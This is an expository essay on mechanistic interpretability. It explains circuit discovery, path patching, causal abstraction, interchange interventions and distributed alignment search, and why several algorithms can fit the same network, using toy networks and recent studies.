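Researchers call a whole circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes corrupted values. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60–80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

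One reason is redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads that normally don't move names took over. These backups act like the second input of an OR gate and make the main heads look less important than they are. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so ablating the main component usually still has a detectable effect. Wang and colleagues also found heads that consistently lower the score of the correct name. A circuit that leaves these out can match or beat the full model on the task but describe the model less accurately.

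### Patching a single path

Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, whereas path patching changes only what a chosen component receives. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network that computes f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input reaches the output by four paths, so they give each path its own copy of the input:

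f1(f0(x₃) + x₂) + f0(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f1 uses f0's output, one can feed a different input into x₃ and leave the other three copies unchanged. If the result hardly changes, that path is unimportant.

If we run the small network on the clean input (1, 1, 0) again and patch only the path from h1 to d with the value 0, o stays at 2 but d falls from 0 to −1. No intervention on the variable h1 could do this, because h1 would have to be 1 for o and 0 for d. Path patching therefore intervenes on an arrow of the graph rather than on a variable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that it is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

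They used it to test a popular account of how transformers continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". On this account, an early head marks each piece of text with the piece before it, and a later "induction head" uses the marks to find what followed "N" last time. The account may well describe a real mechanism, but in a two-layer model its paths explained only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' contribution. Adding paths through other early heads raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.

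### The concept is only a label

If a researcher finds the edges from h1 and h2 to o and writes "S = x + y" next to the two units, the label adds nothing to the causal model. S is not a variable in the graph and has no equation there, so do(S = 1) is undefined, and the model does not show that the choice of realiser affects d.

If the researcher wrote the wrong label "x or y" instead, meaning 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise, the edges would stay the same and pass the same tests of necessity and sufficiency. The label is wrong because o differs between (1, 0) and (1, 1), but the tests show only whether h1 and h2 matter, not what they compute together. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localisation in this way, as finding which parts of a network matter without considering what they compute. ACDC also finds only the subgraph, and the researcher has to interpret its nodes.

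Researchers can still test labels separately. Wang and colleagues calculated what each Name Mover Head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads copy names. But the paper describes the whole algorithm (find the names, remove the repeated one and output the other) only in prose. Testing it as a causal claim requires equations for its steps, and interchange interventions rely on such equations.

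Redrawing the nodes doesn't add a second level either. Merging h1 and h2 gives a node with four possible values, whereas S has three. Some recent circuits use features as nodes, meaning directions in activation space, and S is such a direction. But recovering both units also requires d, so S and d replace h1 and h2 as variables at the same level. Intervening to raise S from 1 to 2 while d stays at −1 then sets h1 to 0.5 and h2 to 1.5, which no input produces.

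### Choosing the grain

A circuit is a useful description of a task only if it recurs across examples of that task and differs from the circuits of other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties consistency and specificity. Li and Subramani tested for them in two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (the task with Mary and John), multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC question sets.

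They used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of many patches at once instead of running each one. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10 per cent of nodes. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (at least 229,376 per model).

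They measured consistency as reuse, the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they zero-ablated circuits and compared the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit with the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits. The difference is the specificity gap.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
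|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits were consistent but hardly task-specific, and the reverse held for neuron-level circuits. Under EAP-IG, removing another task's component-level circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own, because the circuits shared most of their nodes. In one Llama model, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. The circuits were still important, since for most tasks removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition.

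In one exception, ablating the neuron-level circuit for the task with Mary and John didn't change accuracy on that task. At the component level, changing the discovery method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either circuit), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

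The small network shows how the choice of grain can produce such results. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give o = 1. When each is compared with the corrupted input (0, 0, 0), the unit-level circuit contains only h1 for one input and only h2 for the other. If h1 and h2 are grouped into a single node, both inputs have the same circuit, but ablating that node also destroys d. The two inputs have S in common, and o specifically depends on S, but no grouping of units into nodes isolates it.

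It is unclear whether real neurons vary across examples for this reason. Li and Subramani suggest instead that MLP blocks may be general infrastructure and that networks may pack many features into the same components. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, which suggests that the choice of units is not the only problem. For now, researchers have reason to choose components when they want to know which parts a task generally uses, and neurons when they want to disrupt a single task. A claim to have found "the circuit" for a task is hard to interpret without knowing the circuit's level of detail and how it was found.

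### Circuits that survive a change of examples

A circuit can also change when the researcher replaces a few examples with equally good ones. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a procedure that works with any discovery algorithm. The procedure deletes each example with probability p, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is "in" if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs and "out" if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

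They prove that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, the decision on any "in" or "out" component stays the same after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. For images they used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. An edited example affects a run only if it survives deletion, which happens 40 per cent of the time. One edit can therefore lower a component's share of the runs from 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority, but two edits could lower it to 0.31.

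This argument applies to the majority but not to the 0.95 threshold. Suppose the algorithm always includes a component unless one odd photograph is present. Adding that photograph to the dataset could reduce the component's frequency from every run to 60 per cent of runs, and the procedure would then abstain. The guarantee is best understood as ruling out a reversal of the majority, so a second run of the procedure may still return a different circuit.

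The certified circuits were also smaller. On three language tasks with GPT-2 small, they matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58, 38 and 75 per cent fewer edges. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits for individual classes in the image model ResNet-101 reached 95 per cent accuracy, against 83 per cent for uncertified circuits and 78 per cent for the full network. Some caution is warranted about the image results, because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that assigned every picture to that class would score perfectly.

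The certificate covers only changes to the set of examples. It doesn't cover a change of discovery algorithm, which made a large difference in Li and Subramani's study. A component that every task uses could easily be certified. The certificate also doesn't apply to the labels. In the small network, h1 and h2 could both be certified as parts of the circuit for o whether the researcher had labelled them "x + y" or "x or y".

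## Causal abstraction as two models joined by a map

A circuit has no equation for S. Causal abstraction supplies one by giving the algorithm its own structural causal model. (Another approach keeps both levels in one model and adds S = h1 + h2 as a constraint.) Under causal abstraction, the algorithm counts as a correct simplification of the network if interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a match, of increasing strictness.

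### Exact transformations

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave the definition that later ones tighten. It uses two maps between a detailed model N and a simpler model A. The alignment map τ turns each complete state of N into a state of A, and a further map ω turns each intervention on N into an intervention on A. A is an exact transformation of N if, for every allowed intervention i,

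τ(P_N^do(i)) = P_A^do(ω(i))

The left side is the probability distribution over N's states after intervention i, translated by τ. The right side is the distribution over A's states after the corresponding intervention. The two sides are equal when intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. In mathematical terms, the two routes commute. Because a neural network is deterministic, a researcher can check this condition one input at a time.

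In the small network, let τ keep x, y, z and o, compute S = h1 + h2, and drop the rest. On the input (1, 1, 0), the intervention do(h1 = 0, h2 = 1) corresponds to do(S = 1). The network returns o = 1, and the algorithm returns S + z = 1. The other realiser of S = 1, do(h1 = 1, h2 = 0), gives the same result. But if A also contains d, the condition fails, because the two realisers give different values of d, while A has only one value of d for do(S = 1) on this input.

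Rubenstein and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. Doctors once thought total cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, and they ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, so the effect of raising it depends on which of the two a diet raises. Total cholesterol corresponds to S, LDL to h1, HDL to h2 and heart disease to d, since switching on h1 raises d and switching on h2 lowers it.

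The map ω must meet two conditions. First, every intervention on A must correspond to at least one on N, so that a researcher could implement any intervention the algorithm's model allows by intervening on the network. Second, the map must preserve order, which means that if intervention j does everything that i does and sets further variables, ω(j) must extend ω(i) in the same way.

### The set of allowed interventions

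The commuting condition has to hold only for a chosen set of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Someone who can't reach the switch can still remove either bulb or both, so the chosen set contains those interventions and doing nothing.

Some interventions must be left out of the allowed set because they have no high-level counterpart. In the small network, do(h1 = 1) makes S equal to 1 + y, which is 1 on some inputs and 2 on others. An intervention on A would have to hold some variable constant, and this one holds none constant. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the same problem in an example with 99 voters in three groups. The simpler model records only each group's total, and it isn't clear which intervention on the totals should correspond to fixing one person's vote. The example works because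 its allowed interventions change only which advertisements the campaign runs.

If the set of allowed interventions is too small, however, a wrong model can qualify as an abstraction. Suppose A contains d with the equation "d = x − y if S = 1, and 0 otherwise". This is right on all eight normal runs and after do(h1 = 0, h2 = 0) and do(h1 = 1, h2 = 1), because those interventions make d equal 0 in both models. If the allowed set contains only these interventions, A is an exact transformation of the network. But on the input (1, 1, 0), do(h1 = 0, h2 = 1) gives d = −1 in the network, while A predicts 0. So a claim that an algorithm abstracts a network is incomplete without the set of interventions it covers.

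### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern think exact transformations can relate models that differ in important ways. One reason is that comparing probability distributions can hide a difference. Suppose the small network had another output, e, equal to 1 when exactly one of h1 and h3 is on. In a high-level model with only h1 and e, e could be a fair coin toss that h1 doesn't affect. Since z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, e is 1 half of the time whether a researcher sets h1 to 0 or to 1, so the distributions match. But in the network, flipping h1 flips e on every input.

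Their *uniform transformation* excludes such cases by requiring the match to hold for every input distribution. If z were 1 in 90% of runs, e would be 1 in 10% of runs under do(h1 = 1) and in 90% under do(h1 = 0), so no independent coin would fit both.

The other problem is that the modeller may choose ω separately from τ, which can also hide differences. Under the next definition, *abstraction*, τ determines ω. Geiger and colleagues' version applies τ to every network state compatible with an intervention. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some setting of A's variables, ω maps the intervention to that setting. For do(h1 = 0, h2 = 1), the result is all states with S = 1, so the counterpart is do(S = 1). For do(h1 = 1), the result is all states in which S is 1 or 2, which no single setting describes, so there is no counterpart.

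*Strong abstraction* also requires every possible intervention on A to have a counterpart in the network. The small network meets this requirement because the units can realise S = 0, 1 and 2. If S had a fourth possible value, 3, no setting of h1 and h2 would realise it, and the abstraction would not be strong.

### A separate cluster for each variable

The strictest of these definitions is *constructive abstraction*. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping clusters, one for each high-level variable, with an optional cluster for variables the algorithm ignores. Each high-level variable is a function of its own cluster alone. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains, these functions completely determine τ.

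Beckers and Halpern expected this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that it classes as strong but not constructive, because their high-level variables do not correspond to clusters of low-level ones.

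Geiger and colleagues show that one can always build such a map in three steps. In the small network they are:

1. Marginalisation drops h3 and d and connects z directly to o.
2. Variable merge combines h1 and h2 into a single variable with four values.
3. Value merge treats (0, 1) and (1, 0) as the same value, which leaves the three values of S.

Circuits allow the first two steps but not the third, value merge, which is also the step that goes wrong if the model keeps d. Geiger and colleagues relate value merge to the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. Saying that a target's being crimson caused a peck is misleading, because it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, explaining o = 1 by (0, 1) wrongly suggests that (1, 0) would have led to a different value of o.

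The requirement that clusters not overlap is a serious restriction for neural networks. S and d both depend on h1 and h2, so no model with both as variables is a constructive abstraction over the units. In trained networks, the same neurons typically help to represent many concepts, so the clusters for those concepts would have to overlap.

### A rotated network and interchange interventions

A second network has the same inputs and output values as the first, but only two hidden units, p = S + z and q = S − z, where S is still x + y. Its output is o = p. The algorithm "compute S, then add z" ought to describe this network too, but each unit depends on both S and z, so neither represents S alone.

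The standard test is an interchange intervention. A researcher copies an internal value from the network's run on a source input into its run on a base input, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the outputs. The first step is called activation patching, though Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

Let the base be (0, 0, 1), which has S = 0 and z = 1, and let the source be (1, 1, 0), which has S = 2 and z = 0. Swapping S in the algorithm gives 2 + 1 = 3. In the network, the possible swaps give:

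| Taken from the source | p | q | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Unit p | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Unit q | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both units | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S only | 3 | 1 | 3 |

No choice of units to swap gives 3. To swap S alone, the researcher computes S = (p + q)/2 and z = (p − q)/2, replaces S = 0 with S = 2, keeps z = 1, and converts back to p = 3 and q = 1. The network also reaches this state on the input (1, 1, 1). Swapping unit p instead gives p = 2 and q = −1, which corresponds to S = 0.5 and z = 1.5, and no input produces that state.

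Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The rotated network has eight possible inputs, which give 64 pairs of base and source. Swapping S itself produces a match on all 64. Swapping unit p makes the output equal to the source's S plus the source's z, whereas the algorithm predicts the source's S plus the base's z, so the two match exactly when the base and source have the same z, which is true of half the pairs. Swapping unit q leaves the output unchanged and produces a match on only 24 pairs, or 37.5 per cent. If the base and source are always the same input, the score is the algorithm's ordinary accuracy at predicting the network's outputs.

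The score can distinguish between algorithms that ordinary accuracy can't. Suppose a researcher claims that h1 and h2 in the original small network hold T = y + z, and that the network then adds x. This algorithm always gives the right sum. But with the same base and source as before, swapping h1 and h2 gives o = 3 in the network, while swapping T gives 0 + 1 = 1 in the algorithm. Over all 64 pairs, this hypothesis also scores only 37.5 per cent.

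Interchange interventions also determine how to label activations. Geiger and colleagues label an internal state with the value that the algorithm's variable has on the input that produced the state, and they leave states that no input produces unlabelled. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, the labels contradict each other and the abstraction fails. This procedure requires no separate choice between the realisers of S = 1, because the source input determines which one is used.

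### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance that S lies halfway between two units. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by optimisation. The researcher picks a place in the network, an algorithm and one of its variables. DAS then looks for a subspace of the activations such that swapping only the part within it makes the network give the answers that the algorithm predicts. With h_b for the activations on the base and h_s for those on the source, the patched activations are

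h = h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. Training adjusts only R, by gradient descent on the difference between the patched network's output and the algorithm's prediction. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

In the rotated network, h_b = (1, −1) and h_s = (2, 2), so they differ by (1, 3). The part of this difference along the diagonal direction (1, 1) is (2, 2). Adding it to the base gives (3, 1), as before.

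One pair of inputs isn't enough to find the diagonal. The direction (2, 1) turns the base into (3, 0), which also gives o = 3. On a different pair, with base (0, 0, 0) and source (1, 1, 0), the same direction gives o = 2.4 instead of 2. DAS therefore trains on many pairs, and researchers measure its accuracy on pairs left out of training.

The restriction to rotations matters because, if R could be any function, almost any algorithm would fit almost any network, as several later proofs show.

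Geiger and colleagues report that DAS works on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. They could not tell from inspecting the trained weights whether the network used the obvious three-step algorithm, but after a learned rotation of a hidden layer, the algorithm was a constructive abstraction of the network.

### Transformations of mechanisms

A rotation changes what it means to intervene. In the rotated network, do(S = 2) should leave z alone, so it can't simply set p and q to constants. The new equations are p = 2 + (f_p − f_q)/2 and q = 2 − (f_p − f_q)/2, where f_p and f_q are the values that the original equations return. Unlike a soft intervention, this operation builds the new equations from the original ones. Geiger and colleagues call such an operation an interventional, and extend the definition of exact transformation to it.

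Interventionals include every way of turning one model into another with the same variables, which is far too broad. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families that behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice gives the same result as the second setting alone. They call such a family an intervention algebra. Setting the digits of a number is a simple example, since changing the tens and units digits gives the same result in either order.

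S and z pass this test in the rotated network, but S and p do not. Starting from (1, −1), setting p to 0 and then S to 2 gives (2.5, 1.5), while the reverse order gives (0, 1). Geiger and colleagues define the modular features of a network as sets of variables that pass the test after a reversible change of coordinates. Constructive abstraction can then form its clusters from features instead of neurons, which lets it handle concepts that share neurons. The change of coordinates may be non-linear, because Geiger and colleagues do not want to assume that networks represent concepts as directions.

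### Degrees of faithfulness

An algorithm that people can understand is unlikely to match a large network on every intervention, so researchers need to measure how closely the two match. Geiger and colleagues build a measure from three choices: how to compare two states, how often to test each intervention, and how to combine the results. Interchange intervention accuracy scores each test as a match or a mismatch and averages the scores.

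*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead of the average, which suits someone who needs a worst-case guarantee. If we take unit p of the rotated network to be S, the output is wrong by 1 on half of the pairs, so the average error is 0.5 and the largest is 1. The same paper proves that, for constructive maps that satisfy a consistency condition, one can treat an approximate abstraction as an exact abstraction of a slightly different low-level model. The error then measures how far the real network is from an idealised one that runs the algorithm perfectly.

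### One description for many methods

Geiger and colleagues use the theory to compare interpretability methods by the high-level model that each one tests. LIME, at one extreme, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs near a chosen input. Its high-level model needs only an input and an output. Two networks with the same behaviour get the same explanation even if their internals differ, so LIME provides no evidence about what happens inside a network.

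The high-level model for ablation needs one more variable, a switch for whether the researcher has disabled the component. The high-level model for the usual circuit test has the same form, and neither model has a variable for the concept itself. Path patching is a nested interchange intervention, which fixes some variables to the values they have under another interchange intervention.

Causal scrubbing starts from an algorithm. It replaces activations with those from other inputs on which the algorithm's variable has the same value, and checks whether performance is maintained. In the small network, it could replace the units' state (0, 1) with (1, 0), since both have S = 1, and o would not change. Geiger and colleagues still classify the method with ablation, because it uses the algorithm only to choose these inputs and never sets S to a new value in the algorithm to see what should follow.

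Sparse autoencoders map activations to a much longer list of features, most of which are zero on any input, and then map them back. This would be a reversible change of coordinates, like a rotation, if the reconstruction were perfect. In practice the reconstruction always has some error, so intervening on the features only approximates intervening on the network. Activation steering also transforms a mechanism, because it adds a vector to the activations and the new value therefore depends on the output of the old equation.

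This shared vocabulary lets readers compare two results, though it doesn't make any of the methods more accurate. The comparison matters because a high score for a model with a single switch supports a much weaker conclusion than a high score for a model with the algorithm's variables.

### Three or more levels

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose. If A is an exact transformation of N, and B is an exact transformation of A, then B is an exact transformation of N. The composite map applies the alignment map from N to A, then the one from A to B.

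In the small network, a third level might record only whether S and o are odd or even. Its equation makes o odd when exactly one of S and z is odd. Because S = 0 and S = 2 count as the same state, "S is even" has the realisers (0, 0) and (1, 1), and "S is odd" has (0, 1) and (1, 0). The composite map from the units checks whether they differ. A researcher who has verified both steps doesn't need to test the third level against the network again.

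With approximate abstractions, the errors of successive steps can add up. Suppose model A matches the network on 95 per cent of interventions and model B matches A on 95 per cent of the corresponding ones. B can fail to match the network only where at least one of the steps fails, so it matches on at least 90 per cent. After ten such steps, the guarantee is only 50 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because errors can coincide or cancel. Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald argued in 2021 that, under any good measure of abstraction error, the errors of the individual steps should limit the error of the whole in this way.

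To keep errors under control, the measure of error must be one that translation to a coarser level cannot increase, and not every measure meets this condition. If A is wrong about o by 1 on a scale from 0 to 3, the error seems moderate, but at the odd-or-even level it is as large as an error can be. The two scores must also refer to the same interventions. A test of B against A that uses every value of S equally often gives little information about a network in which one of those values is rare.

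### How Llama adds months

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* had already applied these definitions to language models in 2021, in a study of how BERT, an early transformer, judges whether one sentence follows from another. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, from May 2026, applies the current methods to a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, to study how it answers prompts such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so the model might move around a circle of twelve months. Or it might add 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answers, so only interventions can distinguish them.

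The study used months, weekdays, hours of the day and plain addition of numbers up to 100. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 per cent of month prompts, 92 per cent of weekday prompts and 97 per cent of hour prompts. The study then used DAS to look for three variables at the last position of the prompt: the starting month (or day, or hour), the number to add, and the answer. For example, copying the starting-month variable from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

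In the cyclic tasks, interchange intervention accuracy just before the MLP block of layer 18 was above 95 per cent for both the starting point and the number to add. Just after the block, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and the accuracy for the answer reached 100 per cent. This is good evidence that the block combines the two inputs. Plain addition showed the same pattern at the same layer, even though DAS searched for each task's subspaces separately.

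To find out what the block computes, the study patched between tasks. When it copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. Across the three cyclic tasks, such patches at layer 18 produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time, and for months they did so about as often as the unpatched model answers correctly. Patching from a month prompt into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. This count includes cases where the model output the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14.

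The most telling result is that, after patching, the model output different numbers for sums that lead to the same month. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, so a model that moved around a circle of months would not need to distinguish them. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as with "twenty months after October", it had often computed the right sum, which patching recovered in 63 per cent of interventions. The network therefore seems to contain an ordinary sum as an intermediate variable. Later layers then convert the sum to a month, such as 14 to February. This conversion is a further step of the computation, not a coarser description of the addition.

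The study also traced the sum to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. These neurons represent the sum by its position in repeating cycles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing these features moved the answers as predicted, but only after the study multiplied their size by ten, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry relevant information. The evidence favours addition over movement around a circle, but patching succeeded only 40 to 60 per cent of the time, far short of the exact match in the definitions.

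### Where an interpretation holds

An intermediate score, such as 78 per cent accuracy, could mean that the algorithm is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a method for distinguishing these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and draw a graph with a line between any two inputs for which swaps work in both directions. They then search for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 per cent of pairs have a line between them, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

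The rotated network shows why this helps. If a researcher takes unit p to be S, the score is 50 per cent, which looks like noise on its own. In the graph, the inputs fall into two groups, z = 0 and z = 1. Every swap within a group works and every swap between the groups fails, which shows that p mixes S with z.

Li and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned on 20,000 examples to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C. A, B and C were each true half the time, and the model reached 99.7 per cent accuracy. They began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. At one early position, DAS found a subspace that seemed to hold this answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. In the graph, swaps worked well among inputs for which "A and B" was false. The answer on those inputs equals C, so a feature that tracks only C looks like the answer.

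A short calculation supports this reading. If the subspace contained only C, swapping it would always give the predicted answer when C is true in the source. When C is false, the prediction would hold only if "A and B" had the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore about 81 per cent, close to the observed 78.

Li and colleagues next added "A and B" to the algorithm as a variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at a later position. They then repeated the diagnosis on a weaker alignment at an earlier position and found A as a separate component. This improves on methods that only grade a hypothesis, because the researchers could use the failures to identify the missing variable. However, the test was favourable because they already knew the formula and could recognise its parts in the groups. For a task without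 a known formula, someone would still have to work out what the inputs in a group have in common.

### Certifying a score

Researchers can test every interchange intervention only in small examples, and have to sample interventions for a language model. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for the task with two pairs of objects, using three possible shapes. The network has 81 possible inputs, but taking the values of both intermediate variables from separate source inputs allows 81³, or 531,441, interventions.

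*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, treats the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and calculates how precisely a sample estimates it. A simple bound requires log(2/δ)/(2ε²) tests for a margin of ±ε at confidence 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, this is 738 tests for a margin of five percentage points and about 18,400 for a margin of one.

That bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. In practice, people watch the score and stop when it looks good, which makes false claims more likely. The paper instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that stay valid however often someone checks them. Its method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and corrects for this by giving those tests less weight in the average. A version that adapts to how much the results vary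 needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the paper's experiments. These covered simplified models of digit-recognition networks and the GPT-2 small circuit for the task with Mary and John. Some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

The certificate applies only to the chosen distribution of interventions. Swapping each high-level variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, and the paper treats their results as separate claims. In the rotated network, swapping unit p has the effect expected from swapping S whenever the source and base inputs have the same z. If a researcher drew inputs that agreed on z nine times out of ten, they could correctly certify an accuracy of about 90 per cent for the wrong alignment.

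## How many high-level models fit the same network

A high interchange intervention accuracy shows that an algorithm fits a network, but other algorithms may fit equally well. In the original small network, swapping h1 and h2 together matches "compute S = x + y, then add z" on all 64 pairs of inputs. Swapping h2 and h3 together also matches "compute T = y + z, then add x" on all 64. T scored only 37.5 per cent earlier because it was assigned to h1 and h2. A third algorithm, which starts with x + z, fits h1 and h3 in the same way.

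The network adds all three units in a single step, so each pair of units contributes its own sum. But someone who tested only S would probably report that the network adds x and y first.

S and T are different explanations, rather than one explanation in different words, if some network implements only one of them. The rotated network, with p = S + z and q = S − z, implements S but not T. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give p = 1 and q = 1, but T is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so T can't be determined from the activations. An algorithm that stores 2S and halves it later fits exactly the same networks as the S algorithm, because a researcher only has to relabel the values. Algorithms that share all their implementations in this way differ only in notation. S and T share only some, including the small network, so they are different explanations.

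### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in trained networks small enough that they could check huge numbers of candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it using both of the approaches that interpretability researchers use, one starting from a circuit and the other from an algorithm.

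For the circuit search, they listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. Then, for each circuit, they listed layer by layer every logic gate whose values were consistent with a unit's activations. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The total excludes interpretations in which several units together represent one gate.

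To search for algorithms, Méloux and colleagues started from a formula and looked for its steps in the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They count 56 formulas that use only AND, OR and negation and are at most three operations deep. In the example network, they tried only two algorithms on every possible group of units and found 159 placements with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, including some for each algorithm.

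The circuit count probably exaggerates the problem. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it, and the gate labels only had to agree with recorded activations. The 159 placements are more worrying because they passed the interventional test.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less spare capacity for each task.

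It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. But those layers had only three units each, so this is still a result about a tiny network attached to a larger one.

Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters, since physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. I don't think the comparison settles the question, because those formulations always make the same predictions, whereas two algorithms that fit equally well on one set of inputs may disagree on others.

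### Any algorithm in almost any network

Those searches looked for variables in groups of whole units. Methods such as DAS transform the activations first, so they can search many more possible locations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves, under five assumptions, that if the transformation can be any reversible function of a layer, every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network also matches it on every interchange intervention.

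The small network shows how this is possible. A contrived algorithm could compute W, which is 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise, and then o = W + 2xy + z. It gives the right sum on every input, although the network does not compute the sum this way. If we swap W = 1 from the input (1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 1, 1), the algorithm predicts 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, a total that no input can produce.

To make the network agree, we number the eight inputs from 0 to 7 by reading them as binary numbers, so (1, 0, 0) is 4 and (1, 1, 1) is 7. We let the map turn the activations for input n into three new coordinates that all equal n. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can call the first one "W" and look up the value of W from it. If we run input 7 but replace its first coordinate with the one from input 4, we get (4, 7, 7). No normal run has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations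 they stand for. We choose h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and h3 = 1, and the network outputs 4, as predicted.

We can do the same for the other 55 mixed combinations, because infinitely many activations add up to any given total. W then scores 100 per cent. The map is in effect a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answer to every swap, and the network only adds up three numbers that we picked for their total.

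The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It assumes that:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are. There are then always enough codes for the inputs and enough unused activations for the swaps.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The rotated network violates this, which is why T cannot fit it under any map.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some activations that make that answer the clear winner.
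- The network has a unit for each variable of the algorithm, in the right order, and at least one spare unit in each layer. The spare unit preserves the information about the base input.
- The network solves the task, so it already agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

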